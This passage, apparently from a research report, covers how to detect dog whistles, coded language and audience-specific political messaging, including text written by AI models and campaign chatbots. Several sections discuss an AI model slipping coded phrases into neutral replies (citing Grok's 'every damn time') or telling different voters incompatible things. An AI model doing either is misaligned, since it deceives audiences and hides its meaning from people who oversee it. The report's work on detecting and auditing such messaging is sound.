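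Two annotators labelled 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, and just under half contained a code. Three models then had to identify which posts contained a code and copy out the coded words. The table compares their results, in per cent, with and without the taxonomy in the prompt.

| Model | Taxonomy in prompt | Posts judged correctly | Precision on coded words | Recall on coded words | F1 on coded words |
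|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 78.5 | 79.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 84.3 | 70.7 | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 82.2 | 74.6 | 61.8 | 67.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 83.2 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 79.8 | 68.3 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 82.8 | 71.3 | 58.9 | 64.5 |

The taxonomy helped GPT-5.4 most. With it, the model found many more coded words but also flagged more words that weren't coded. Models did worse with some older, narrower taxonomies than with none, perhaps because those taxonomies led them to miss other kinds of code.

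Even with the taxonomy, the models missed more than a third of the coded words or failed to mark them accurately. GPT-5.4 did worst on posts in which an existing word or sign had acquired a new meaning, the class to which most dog whistles belong. It recognised 71 per cent of these posts, compared with 95 per cent of posts containing formal ciphers.

The same prompts also improved results on 800 Chinese reviews labelled by another team, although the researchers had not adapted the taxonomy to Chinese. GPT-5.4's recall on coded words rose from 12.1 to 36.0 per cent. In a separate test of Chinese reviews, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best recall, a small Qwen model had the best precision, and DeepSeek V3.2 had the best balance of the two. An evaluator could therefore use one model to search widely and another to check the results.

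### Codes that are new, ordinary or made for one occasion

A new code is missing from both the glossary and the training data of older models. In 2020 a white man shot Ahmaud Arbery, a black man who was out jogging, and racists then began using "jogger" as a code for black people. EarShot missed it and usually returned older terms. A model can work out some new codes from how they are built, and in the TikTok and Bluesky posts about 15 per cent of coded expressions combined two or more known methods. But Firoozfar and colleagues say their taxonomy would need revising if people invented a new kind of code.

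Many established codes are hard to find because each word in them is harmless on its own. EarShot missed "Federal Reserve", which some antisemites use to refer to Jews, because people use the phrase in so many other contexts. Its filtered version did best on two of the three collections when it extracted only single words, a setting that cannot find phrases like this one. A language model can process the whole phrase but may still miss its coded meaning. When Mendelsohn and her colleagues gave GPT-4 a message containing "did you see Kyle?", which sounds like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil", GPT-4 detected white supremacy but missed the phrase and made up another explanation.

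Ordinary words can also reveal a writer's politics without being coded. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that language models pick up political signals from everyday words in discussions of general topics. A judge could use this ability to notice that a text sounds like one community's writing, even if it contains no listed term, but it would also flag many people who simply write the way their community does.

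People may also invent a code for a single conversation. *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (2024) describes criminals who make up euphemisms as they talk, and reports that methods built for known euphemisms fail on these new ones. A new euphemism has no earlier uses to count, so a detector has to use the surrounding conversation to identify words that do not fit. A speech with a coherent surface meaning may contain no such words.

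Fillies and Robertson (2026) argue in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that heavily disguising a message makes it harder for readers as well as detectors to understand. A dog whistle largely avoids this problem because insiders already know the phrase.

### When a model is the author

New codes should matter less for text that a model writes unprompted than for posts on a forum. The model can reuse a community's code only if it has encountered that code, and a judge trained on similar text at about the same time has probably encountered it too. The judge may not recognise a code if the model receives recent material, as Grok did when it replied to users' posts, so the evaluator should show the judge the same material. A list of terms would also need to allow for variations, such as Grok's "every damn time".

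A code made for one occasion is dangerous mainly when a user explains it in the prompt or when insiders can work it out from something they already know. An evaluator needs the prompt to look for that explanation. A hint based on shared knowledge, like "rabbit" for "hat" in Avsian and Heck's word game, needs no explanation. The models in that game revealed too much to outsiders, but such hints will become a bigger problem if models get better at writing them.

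The most serious gap is ordinary phrases that have a special meaning for only one community. A model could learn a phrase like "wonder-working power" from sermons and use it in reply to a neutral request, so the prompt would contain no evidence of a code. A judge may recognise that phrase because scholars have written about it. If nobody has written about a phrase, the evaluator would have to find out how the community uses it and how everyone else does.

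## Measuring how differently two audiences read the same text

In February and March 2021, Swedish researchers showed members of a survey panel sentences containing words that politicians might be using as codes. They asked the panelists to replace each of these words with a word or phrase of their own that kept the sentence's meaning. Someone who replaces "re-migration" with "deportation" has probably understood the word in its coded sense, and the researchers could learn this without having to mention codes.

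*Can political dogwhistles be predicted by distributional methods* (Boholm, Rönnerstrand and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,045 people completed this replacement test, which covered twelve words. A 2025 paper by many of the same researchers gives the number as 900, which fits better with the sample of 1,780 and the 51 per cent participation rate reported in both papers. Coders then sorted the replacements by whether they expressed the coded meaning, the literal meaning, or neither.

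An evaluator could estimate a phrase's sensitivity and specificity by giving the same test to insiders and outsiders and counting the coded replacements in each group.

Both estimates may be too low. The instructions draw attention to the word, so an outsider who would have missed the code in a speech may work it out while looking for a substitute. An insider who understands the code but wants to keep it deniable can write down the literal meaning.

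### A ratio for tracking a word's meaning

The survey shows how people understood the words in 2021. To study earlier years, Boholm and his co-authors combined the replacements with political posts from 2000 to 2022 on Flashback, a large Swedish forum where anonymous users often express extreme opinions. They chose four expressions that were common enough on the forum and on which the coders had agreed well: "re-migration", "globalist", *förortsgäng* ("suburban gang") and *berika* ("enrich"). The coded meaning of *förortsgäng* is a gang of immigrants. Anti-immigrant writers use *berika* sarcastically for crime and destruction by immigrants.

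For each year, the researchers computed an average embedding of the posts containing the expression. They compared it with the average embedding of the survey's coded replacements, and then with that of the literal ones. The measure of closeness was *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity to the coded replacements is the in-group score, IS, and the similarity to the literal replacements is the out-group score, OS. The in-group/out-group ratio is

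IS / (IS + OS)

If IS is 0.6 and OS is 0.4, the ratio is 0.6, so the forum's use of the word is closer to the coded meaning. The ratio describes how people on the forum use the word, not the percentage of readers who understand the code. Scores of 0.3 and 0.2 would also give a ratio of 0.6, although the word's use would then resemble neither meaning very much.

When an expression's ratio changed a lot from one year to the next, its use on the forum had usually changed a lot too. With the best method, a language model that computes embeddings for whole sentences, changes in the ratio and in the expression's frequency together explained 81 per cent of the variation in how fast the expressions changed. The figure was 43 per cent with two other language models and no more than 25 per cent with older methods that give each word a single embedding. Boholm and colleagues conclude that standard tools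 for detecting changes in meaning can pick up the rise and fall of dog whistles.

The 81 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities are calculated from the same embedding of the expression. If that embedding does not change, neither can the ratio, so some association between them is guaranteed. Repeating the analysis with a ratio built from two irrelevant meanings would have shown how strong that built-in association is. The analysis also pooled four expressions and ignored the direction of change, so it does not show that any of them became more coded over time.

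### The same word on two forums

*Political dogwhistles and community divergence in semantic change* (Boholm and Sayeed, 2023) uses forum posts to test whether coded expressions develop differently in different communities. In 2005, for example, a user of Familjeliv ("family life"), a Swedish forum mainly for parents, wrote that differences enrich people too, while a Flashback user wrote that this might not be the first time some "enricher enriches a native". The paper follows seven expressions, including "help at site", which literally means helping refugees near their homes and in code means not accepting them in Sweden.

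The study measured how much each expression's embedding changed from year to year on each forum. On all five measures, the rates of change on the two forums differed by more than chance would explain. But the measures often gave different results for which expressions had changed most.

The forums also differ in how often people use these words. "Globalist" appeared 31,156 times in the Flashback data and 122 times in the Familjeliv data. With so few posts, a word's average embedding can jump from one year to the next even if its meaning is stable. The researchers tried to correct for this by randomly mixing posts from two years and measuring how much "change" still appeared. Their corrected score reflects how certain it is that a word changed, so it probably still depends on the number of posts.

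Boholm and Sayeed did not test ordinary words, which may diverge just as much between a parenting forum and a political one. They describe divergence as a possible sign of an emerging dog whistle, but not as enough to identify one.

In 2025 Boholm and colleagues examined which of the two forums was first to change how it used three coded terms. For every quarter from 2010 to 2024, they measured how close each forum's use of "enrich", "re-migration" and "globalist" came to the coded replacements from the survey. They then tested whether earlier changes on one forum helped predict later changes on the other. For "enrich" and "re-migration", changes on Flashback helped predict changes on Familjeliv three to nine months later, but not the reverse. For "globalist", neither forum clearly led.

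The result for "enrich" is the most reliable, because the other two words were missing from Familjeliv in some quarters and the researchers had to fill in values. Flashback may also have led without influencing Familjeliv, if its users reacted faster to the same news. Either way, an evaluator should test a text on readers soon after it appears, before the code spreads.

Comparing forums takes many examples of a phrase, but an evaluator may have only one speech written by a model. She can still ask two groups of people to read it.

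### Two audiences and three versions

The evaluator needs three versions of the text:

1. The original, with the suspect phrase.
2. A version that paraphrases the phrase and keeps only its surface meaning.
3. A version that states the suspected coded meaning openly.

The researcher recruits readers from the suspected in-group and the out-group. Each reader sees one version of the text, chosen at random, and rates the text or its apparent author. The paraphrased version is the control because it shows how each audience reacts to the rest of the text.

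This design combines parts of existing studies and is not established practice. The hymn experiment had two audiences and three versions of a speech. *White by Another Name?* compared how white and black Christians interpreted the same claim. The Swedish survey offers a way to check what readers understood.

A control paraphrase meant to remove a code can also change the sentence's rhythm or formality, so the evaluator should use several paraphrases. The evaluator should also discard any in which insiders still find the coded meaning.

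The table shows the effects of two speeches in the hymn experiment on each audience, in points on a five-point scale. Each effect is the audience's average for that speech minus its average for the non-religious speech. The last column is the difference between the two audiences' effects.

| Question and version | Effect on Pentecostals | Effect on general sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression, coded | +0.47 | −0.05 | 0.52 |
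| First impression, openly religious | +0.26 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood of voting, coded | +0.24 | −0.14 | 0.38 |
| Likelihood of voting, openly religious | +0.15 | −0.32 | 0.47 |

The two gaps are nearly equal for first impressions, but the openly religious speech has the larger gap for voting. An evaluator who looked only for a large gap would therefore flag an openly religious appeal as readily as a coded one. For first impressions, the coded speech differs from the open one in that the general sample hardly reacted to it.

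### Showing that outsiders do not react

To show that outsiders are indifferent, an evaluator can use an *equivalence test*. Before collecting data, she chooses the largest effect she would consider negligible, such as 0.2 points in either direction. She accepts that the effect is negligible only if its whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2. A result that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because a study with few readers will rarely find a significant effect, even when there is one.

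The published statistics from the hymn experiment allow a rough version of this test. If the three groups in the general sample were about the same size, the standard error of the coded version's effect was about 0.09 points for both questions. The 90 per cent interval is then −0.19 to 0.09 for first impressions and −0.28 to 0.00 for voting. The hymn phrase would just pass on first impressions but fail on voting, where the experiment cannot rule out a loss of more than 0.2 points. Failing does not prove that the phrase lost the candidate votes among outsiders.

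An average near zero can also result from opposing reactions that cancel out. Some outsiders may recognise the code and dislike it, while others simply enjoy the wording.

### Checking what readers understood

Readers' reactions to a text don't reliably show whether they understood it. In the experiments on "anti-Christian bias", black Christians did not take the phrase to mean bias against white people. They still recognised it as a dog whistle, according to one of the researchers, interviewed in the University of Washington's *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles* (2024). An evaluator who measured only whether they drew the racial conclusion might have thought they had missed the code.

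After readers have rated the text, the evaluator can ask them to replace the suspect phrase and describe the kind of person who would write the text, since asking earlier would make them look for a code. If insiders respond to the phrase and give its coded meaning, while outsiders do neither, the text is double-coded in the overt sense. If insiders respond but cannot name a second meaning, the phrase may be influencing them covertly, as Saul thinks the Willie Horton advertisement did to its viewers. If outsiders can explain the code but do not react to it, the code is no longer secret and they do not seem to mind it.

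The open version then shows whether the double-coded message is also a dog whistle. If outsiders rate the open version as highly as the control, the message is not a dog whistle, because the speaker would have lost nothing by speaking plainly.

A language model could help sort the written answers, but its categories need checking. In *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026), four models read 1,260 public comments on a rule about shops that accept food benefits. On a sample that people had labelled, each model correctly told support from opposition about 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But when the models had to name the main arguments themselves, they produced very different lists of themes. An evaluator should therefore give the model fixed definitions of the coded and literal meanings, and have people check a sample of its decisions.

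### The number of readers

The gap between two audiences is hard to measure precisely because it combines four averages, each with its own random error. If every combination of version and audience (a cell) has n readers, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the gap is

2σ / √n

For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap at the 5 per cent significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a gap of 0.3 points, the required number of readers per cell is

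n = 4 × 2.8² / 0.3² ≈ 350

Testing two versions on two audiences therefore takes about 1,400 people. Adding the open version raises the total to 2,100, half of whom must belong to the in-group, and the hymn experiment had only 402 Pentecostals. Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer readers. A gap of 0.52 points, like the one for the hymn phrase, would take only about 116 per cell.

The equivalence test may need even more outsiders. With 350 per version, a phrase that had no effect would pass the 0.2-point test only about 68 per cent of the time. Raising this to 80 per cent takes about 430 per version.

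The replacement test needs far fewer people, since differences in understanding can be much larger than differences in opinion. If 60 per cent of insiders and 30 per cent of outsiders give the coded meaning, about 42 readers from each audience are enough for the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An evaluator could run this test first and then run the full experiment only on phrases that the two audiences understand differently, but this shortcut would miss covert messages.

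### Whether simulated readers can replace people

A small religious or political community may not have a thousand members willing to take a survey, so an evaluator might prefer *simulated readers*, which are language models told to respond as members of each audience would. They are cheap, but they are useful only if they respond as real members do.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had changed the original poster's mind and one that had not. The models played the role of the original poster and judged each reply separately.

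The models' judgements differed from the real posters' in 41 to 46 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The task was difficult because the models were given only one post as information about the poster, and people might also struggle to predict a stranger's reaction. The study is therefore stronger evidence about predicting individuals than about predicting the average of an audience.

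Some of the errors were systematic, though, and would affect averages too. Replies that introduced new material were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to models. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42 per cent of the time and models 24 per cent of the time, although only about 1 per cent of replies were of this kind. The models also agreed with each other more than with people, so averaging several models would not remove the errors they share.

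The point of view in the prompt also affected the results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly reported a change of mind in 37.6 per cent of its judgements and missed a real one in 8.0 per cent. When it was asked to predict the poster's reaction as an observer, it wrongly reported a change in 8.6 per cent and missed one in 38.2 per cent. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. An evaluator could therefore make the same simulated audience look gullible or stubborn by changing the prompt's point of view.

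Chen and colleagues did not describe the posters to the models. Other studies have described people to models, and some of the simulated people knew too much. Panda (2026), in *LLM-Based Visualization Evaluation*, gave Claude 4.6 Sonnet a standard chart-reading test. One prompt described someone who rarely sees charts and struggles with most of them, and another described a professional who works with charts regularly. Both simulated people answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly from images of the charts. The human sample averaged about 65 per cent, and people in its lowest group scored about half or less. The simulated beginner did better than the simulated professional at looking up values and making comparisons.

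An earlier test had better results. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with 96 people who answered questions about hospital discharge instructions. On factual questions, simulated patients with a high level of education matched the corresponding people 88 per cent of the time, and those with a low level did so 72 per cent of the time. Random answers would have matched about 28 per cent. But the match was only 31 to 47 per cent when the prompt described how often the patient visited a doctor or an emergency room. The two education figures also rest on just 32 questions, eight for each of four documents, so they differ by only about five answers.

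Models that simulate members of a community can also lack knowledge that real members have. For *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025), a sociologist wrote 100 questions about politics, religion and gender in Bangladesh. Three Bangladeshi annotators judged that real members of groups such as Buddhists or supporters of a political party gave full answers about 87 per cent of the time. Models playing members of the same groups did so at most 61.7 per cent of the time. The gap was especially large for political and religious minorities. When playing a Buddhist, AI21 Jamba 1.5 Large gave full answers to only 26.7 per cent of questions, while no human group scored below 75 per cent.

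In a test of coded language, simulated outsiders who know too much or simulated insiders who know too little would make the audiences look more alike than they are, so the evaluator would tend to miss real codes. If a model stereotyped a community by playing every member as an extreme one, the audiences could instead look more different than they are. Adding more simulated readers would not solve either problem, because it would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias.

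### Reading as someone who does not know the code

A model that understands a code may be unable to read a text as someone who does not know the code would. People have a similar problem, which psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. They find it hard to set aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less. In Avsian and Heck's word game, models matched people's answers less often when they played the uninformed reader than when they played the informed one.

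*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) measured the problem with short scenes from games. In one, a character who knows no Spanish hears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. The model playing the character has the Spanish sentence in its prompt and can translate it, but should answer as someone who didn't understand.

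Each of the 480 scenes had a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. Zhang measured how often replies mentioned the fact from their own scene, then subtracted how often they mentioned the twin's fact, to cancel out lucky guesses. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, the difference was 67 percentage points when the character didn't know the language being spoken and 72 points when the character couldn't hear the speech. One reply contradicted itself: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though." Most of these models answered correctly when asked directly what the character could understand.

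Commercial models did much better. Five of the six that Zhang tested stayed at or below 9 points in all four main conditions, and three of them, including GPT-6 Sol, stayed at or below 1. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 26 points for speech in a language the character did not know. This fell to 3 when the model reasoned more before answering.

These good results do not always hold when the prompt format changes. When Zhang rearranged the information in the prompt and changed the wording around it, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four models stayed at or below 1. For Gemma-4-31B, a model with downloadable weights, changing only the layout of the scene's data raised the rate from 0 to 62 points. An evaluator would therefore need to check a simulated outsider in the prompt format she plans to use.

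Keeping the secret out of the prompt was the only fix that worked for every model with downloadable weights. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as someone appearing to put something away, and the average rate fell from 61 points to zero.

This fix does not work for dog whistles. The model learned what "wonder-working power" means to churchgoers during training, so the evaluator cannot remove that meaning by editing the prompt. She could show the simulated outsider the paraphrase instead of the original phrase, but then the outsider would read the same text in both versions, and the test would show no effect however obvious the code was.

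Telling the model to ignore the coded meaning would also be too crude, because some real outsiders know the code. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) also finds that models struggle to "unknow" things, and proposes a second model to supervise the first. The supervisor would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and let the simulated person use it with that probability. For a dog whistle, the supervisor would need to estimate the share of outsiders who catch the code, which is what the evaluator is trying to measure.

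An evaluator can still use simulated readers to suggest possible meanings for a phrase, then test those meanings on people. Before relying on simulated readers for more than that, she should give a replacement test to a few dozen people from each audience and compare their answers with the simulated ones. A new survey is better for this than a published one, because published results may be in the model's training data.

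For a recent code, she could also use a model whose training ended before the code appeared. A model trained before 2020 could not have learned the racist use of "jogger", though it would also lack information about later events that real readers know of. No such model exists for an old phrase like "wonder-working power".

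## Finding audience-specific messaging from outside

American political campaigns now use chatbots to text with voters. Javaid (2026), in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, explains that a person nearly always writes the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. One company's chatbot answers within 30 seconds in any language. The chatbots also collect information about what each voter wants, and campaigns use it to shape later messages.

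Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot from the company Convos to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million voters identified as undecided received texts, and over 10,000 replied. Deseret News (2026) adds that Convos trained the chatbot on Taylor's voting history and policy positions.

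None of these reports alleges that a chatbot told different voters incompatible things. But a researcher, journalist or regulator would struggle to find out whether one had, because they don't have the chatbot's prompts or the campaign's plan, and each voter sees only her own conversation.

### Why outsiders see so few messages

Phone companies share no database of political texts, so outsiders usually learn about them from the people who received them (Putterman, 2024). Wisconsin Public Radio could quote one of the texts supporting Taylor because someone had shared it. The companies that sell these chatbots told Javaid that their clients would rather not go public, because some candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and nobody knows yet how the public will react.

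It is therefore hard to say how many campaigns text voters with AI. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. Its target for 2026 was 100, and by July it had reached about half of that. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of Republican consultants and 49 per cent of Democratic ones used AI daily, but those figures include uses such as drafting speeches.

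A researcher could ask volunteers to share their texts, but few of them would have replied and had a conversation. Fewer than one in 100 of the Wisconsin voters replied, so 1,000 volunteers who had received the text would have produced about nine conversations. Vector Political, another company in the business, reports a reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent, which would produce 50 to 100.

Suppose a chatbot makes a certain promise in 2 per cent of its conversations. If a researcher collects n conversations at random, the chance that at least one contains the promise is

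1 − 0.98ⁿ

A researcher who holds nine conversations has a 17 per cent chance of catching an audience-specific promise, and needs about 150 conversations to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Finding a contradiction is harder, because the researcher also has to catch the opposite promise being made to someone else.

### Collecting messages and identifying the sender

The researcher needs details about each recipient, such as age, gender, party and location, and the date each message arrived. Without the dates, she could mistake a policy change between March and May for a difference between audiences. She should also recruit volunteers in advance and ask for every political message they receive. People are more likely to forward a shocking text than a dull one, so a collection of forwarded screenshots can show that a message exists but not how common it is.

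Conversations are harder to compare than advertisements because voters ask different things, so even a chatbot that treats everyone alike will talk about policing to one voter and schools to another. The volunteers could solve this by all sending the same question. Tom Carroll, who co-founded Convos, told Deseret News that anyone who has received one of its texts can reply at any time during the campaign and get an answer. Volunteers could therefore run something close to a matched-prompt audit from outside, although, unlike an evaluator who writes the whole prompt, they could not control what the campaign already knew about them.

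The next step is to group the messages by sender and issue, but the name on a message may not reveal the sender. In October 2024, Progress 2028 ran Facebook and Instagram advertisements that seemed to support Kamala Harris, for example by thanking her for wanting to ban fracking. Putterman traced them to Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit that had registered "Progress 2028" in Virginia as an alternative name. The advertisements truthfully said that Progress 2028 had paid for them, while Progress 2028's text messages named no sponsor. A researcher who sorted messages by sponsor name would not have connected these to the nonprofit's other work.

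Outside observers can also mistakenly group messages from separate sources. Taylor's campaign told Wisconsin Public Radio that it could not control outside groups such as Defend Our Courts. If the campaign and the group had made different promises, that would not have shown that either was telling different voters different things.

### Two opposite advertisements from one sender

Building America's Future also funded the Future Coalition PAC, a political action committee (an organisation that raises money to influence elections). Its 2024 advertisements are a clear example of what an outsider can find. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims* used Snapchat's published advertising data, which lists the ZIP codes (postal districts) each advertiser chose.

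In Michigan ZIP codes with many Muslim voters, the committee presented Harris as a close friend of Israel. The Intercept (2024) quotes one advertisement calling her "a real pro-Israel president, right when we need one." In Pennsylvania ZIP codes with many Jewish voters, the committee called her antisemitic and said she supported "denying Israel the weapons needed to defeat the Hamas terrorists."

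Snapchat's data included the text, sponsor and targeted places for each advertisement, so reporters could match two messages on the same issue and see that their claims conflicted. They had to infer that the committee was targeting Muslims and Jews, because ZIP codes do not identify anyone's religion. The choice of districts and the content of the advertisements make that inference safe here, but a similar inference would be weaker for a message about taxes.

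The committee's funding was harder to trace. 404 Media described Building America's Future as the committee's only funder. Days later, The Intercept cited a new campaign finance filing showing that the Senate Leadership Fund, a group aligned with the Republican leader Mitch McConnell, had given the committee $1.5 million.

Targeted messages can also reach the wrong audience, which gives outsiders another way to discover them. Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris’ Israel record* (2024) had reported the contradiction in September. Eric Levine, a Republican fundraiser, worried that the favourable version would reassure Jewish voters who had doubts about Harris.

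### Measuring differences in wording

Most differences between messages are less obvious than this. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) introduced ways to measure them, using messages whose intended readers were known. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large wrote short appeals for either fossil fuels or clean energy, aimed at men or women in one of four age groups. The prompts for 48 messages gave only these details, while those for another 1,320 added an American region and a theme, such as patriotism or the economy.

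The audit measured word choice with an *odds ratio*. In one of its examples, "driven" makes up 25 of the 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of the 600 in messages to women. The odds of an adjective being "driven" are about 2.9 times as high for men, after a small correction that prevents division by zero. (The paper prints 2.47, which is an arithmetical slip.) For style, separate programs scored each message's formality and emotion. For persuasive framing, Islam calculated an index:

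index = A + M + 0.1 × number of commands

A is (H − L) / (H + L), where H is the number of verbs that make their subject sound powerful and L is the number that make it sound passive. M is calculated the same way from the number of words of certainty, such as "will", and the number of hedges, such as "might". Both range from −1 to 1. The table gives averages for the longer set of messages.

| Model | Certainty, to women | Certainty, to men | Index, to women | Index, to men |
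|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models hedged less when they wrote to men. The difference in the overall index was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral. Islam concludes that messages to men were more assertive, but all three models used slightly more commands when they wrote to women. Llama also wrote more formally to women.

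Messages to people over 65 used far more words expressing warmth, such as "caring", with odds ratios between 3.4 and 6.3. These figures come from the short prompts, which produced only four messages per model for that age group. Age differences in the persuasion index varied between models.

The index is rough. The published averages imply that only about one in six of Llama's messages contained any verb from the list used to calculate A. Some matches were not verbs. One message to older men received the highest possible score for A, apparently because the program counted "storms" in "We've seen storms worsen" as a powerful verb.

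Islam compared messages that argued for the same side, so they differed in tone and emphasis. No readers judged whether one version was more persuasive. Researchers can use these measures on messages collected from voters to choose which pairs to read first for incompatible claims.

### Why a persuasion detector cannot find segmentation

A researcher with thousands of messages might prefer a program that flags the persuasive ones. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 AI-written texts in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The AI texts were based on persuasive passages written by people: news articles in all six languages, plus English-language posts by diplomats on X and arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

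GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B produced new versions of each passage by paraphrasing it, making its persuasion subtler, making its persuasion stronger, or writing a new persuasive text from a one-sentence summary. The same four models then acted as detectors, judging whether texts were persuasive without seeing any examples first. The table gives their F1 scores, in per cent, for the English news articles.

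| Detector | Human-written | Paraphrased | Subtler | Stronger | Newly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.0 | 70.1 | 40.3 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.6 | 72.1 | 45.8 | 81.1 | 87.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.7 | 75.9 | 64.5 | 82.1 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.5 | 75.4 | 65.2 | 79.5 | 81.2 |

Across the three English sources, scores averaged 9.75 per cent higher for newly written texts than for the human originals, and 5.33 per cent higher for strengthened texts. Making the persuasion subtler lowered scores by 20.42 per cent. The other five languages showed the same pattern. In German, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 72.0 per cent on human texts, 94.1 on newly written ones and 44.1 on subtle ones.

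These scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the texts in each test were persuasive, so a program that called every text persuasive would score 66.7 per cent. On the human-written arguments from ChangeMyView, none of the four detectors did noticeably better than that. The detectors are older models, and current ones may catch more.

The subtle texts were probably still persuasive. Trained annotators checked 400 of the English texts, including some written by each method, and about 98 per cent met the criteria for persuasion. The subtle versions used "might" more often than human-written texts did, so Islam's index would tend to give them low scores too. A researcher who used either tool to decide what to read could easily miss them.

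Modzelewski and colleagues also found that the AI texts had a more varied vocabulary, less repetition and fewer function words, such as articles and prepositions, than the human ones. Features like these could help identify AI authorship, but they would not show segmentation either, because a campaign can send one AI-written text to every voter, and people can write two contradictory advertisements without AI. Segmentation is a difference between messages, so a program has to compare messages to find it.

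Recipients also can't tell from their own message what others were told. Government Technology described a campaign that sent AI-personalised letters using information from voter files, such as the recipient's street and whether they had voted in recent primaries. Some people noticed the personalisation and called the letters creepy, but they had no way to tell from their own letter whether the candidate had promised their neighbours something else.

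### What the law lets outsiders see

The United States has no federal rule that requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, according to Deseret News. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, Javaid reports. Voters then know they are talking to a chatbot, but the disclosure does not let anyone compare what the chatbot tells different people.

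Public archives of political advertisements can help outsiders find audience-specific messaging, but American archives vary in what they make available. Snapchat's data revealed the contradictory advertisements about Harris. Meta's archive showed where the Progress 2028 advertisements ran, but Putterman found that X's did not allow searches for advertisements aimed at American users.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, goes much further. Every political advertisement must name its sponsor and link to a notice about its funding. If an online advertiser uses personal data to choose its audience, it must also disclose which groups it targeted, how and why, and whether AI helped to target or deliver the advertisement. This disclosure requirement does not cover AI that only wrote the text. Advertisers may use only data collected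 directly from the person, with explicit consent, and may not profile people by sensitive characteristics such as religion or political belief.

The regulation also creates a public repository where anyone can search online political advertisements for seven years after they last ran. A researcher could look up one sponsor, sort its advertisements by target group and compare the claims. The European Commission adopted the repository's technical rules in April 2026 and launched a pilot version on 12 October, but the repository is not yet fully operational, according to the Commission's page *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. Journalists, approved researchers and some other groups can already ask advertising companies for their records, usually free of charge, and should get an answer within a month.

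The largest platforms responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, according to Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2025). Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Its ban took effect on 6 October 2025. Researchers gained stronger rights to information about political advertisements just as two of the main platforms stopped running them.

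Candidates can still post on these platforms without paying. In a later report on Hungary, Liberties found that influencers' paid political posts can also stay out of the repository, because they look like ordinary posts. As of January 2026, Hungary had not appointed an authority to enforce the rules.

The regulation's transparency rules cover texts and phone calls only when a political advertising service is involved. A volunteer who texts her friends is exempt, but a company paid to run a chatbot like the one in Wisconsin would probably count as one, so its messages would need labels. If a party ran the chatbot itself, only the rules on targeting would apply. An ordinary AI assistant that adapted its political answers to each user, with no sponsor, would probably not count as advertising.

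Even for a paid chatbot, the regulation does not specify whether the repository must include an answer written for a single voter. Publishing such answers could also reveal what the voter had said. For now, researchers in Europe who want to compare these answers would have to rely on voters who share their conversations, as in the United States.

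## Deciding whether a second meaning is intended and harmful

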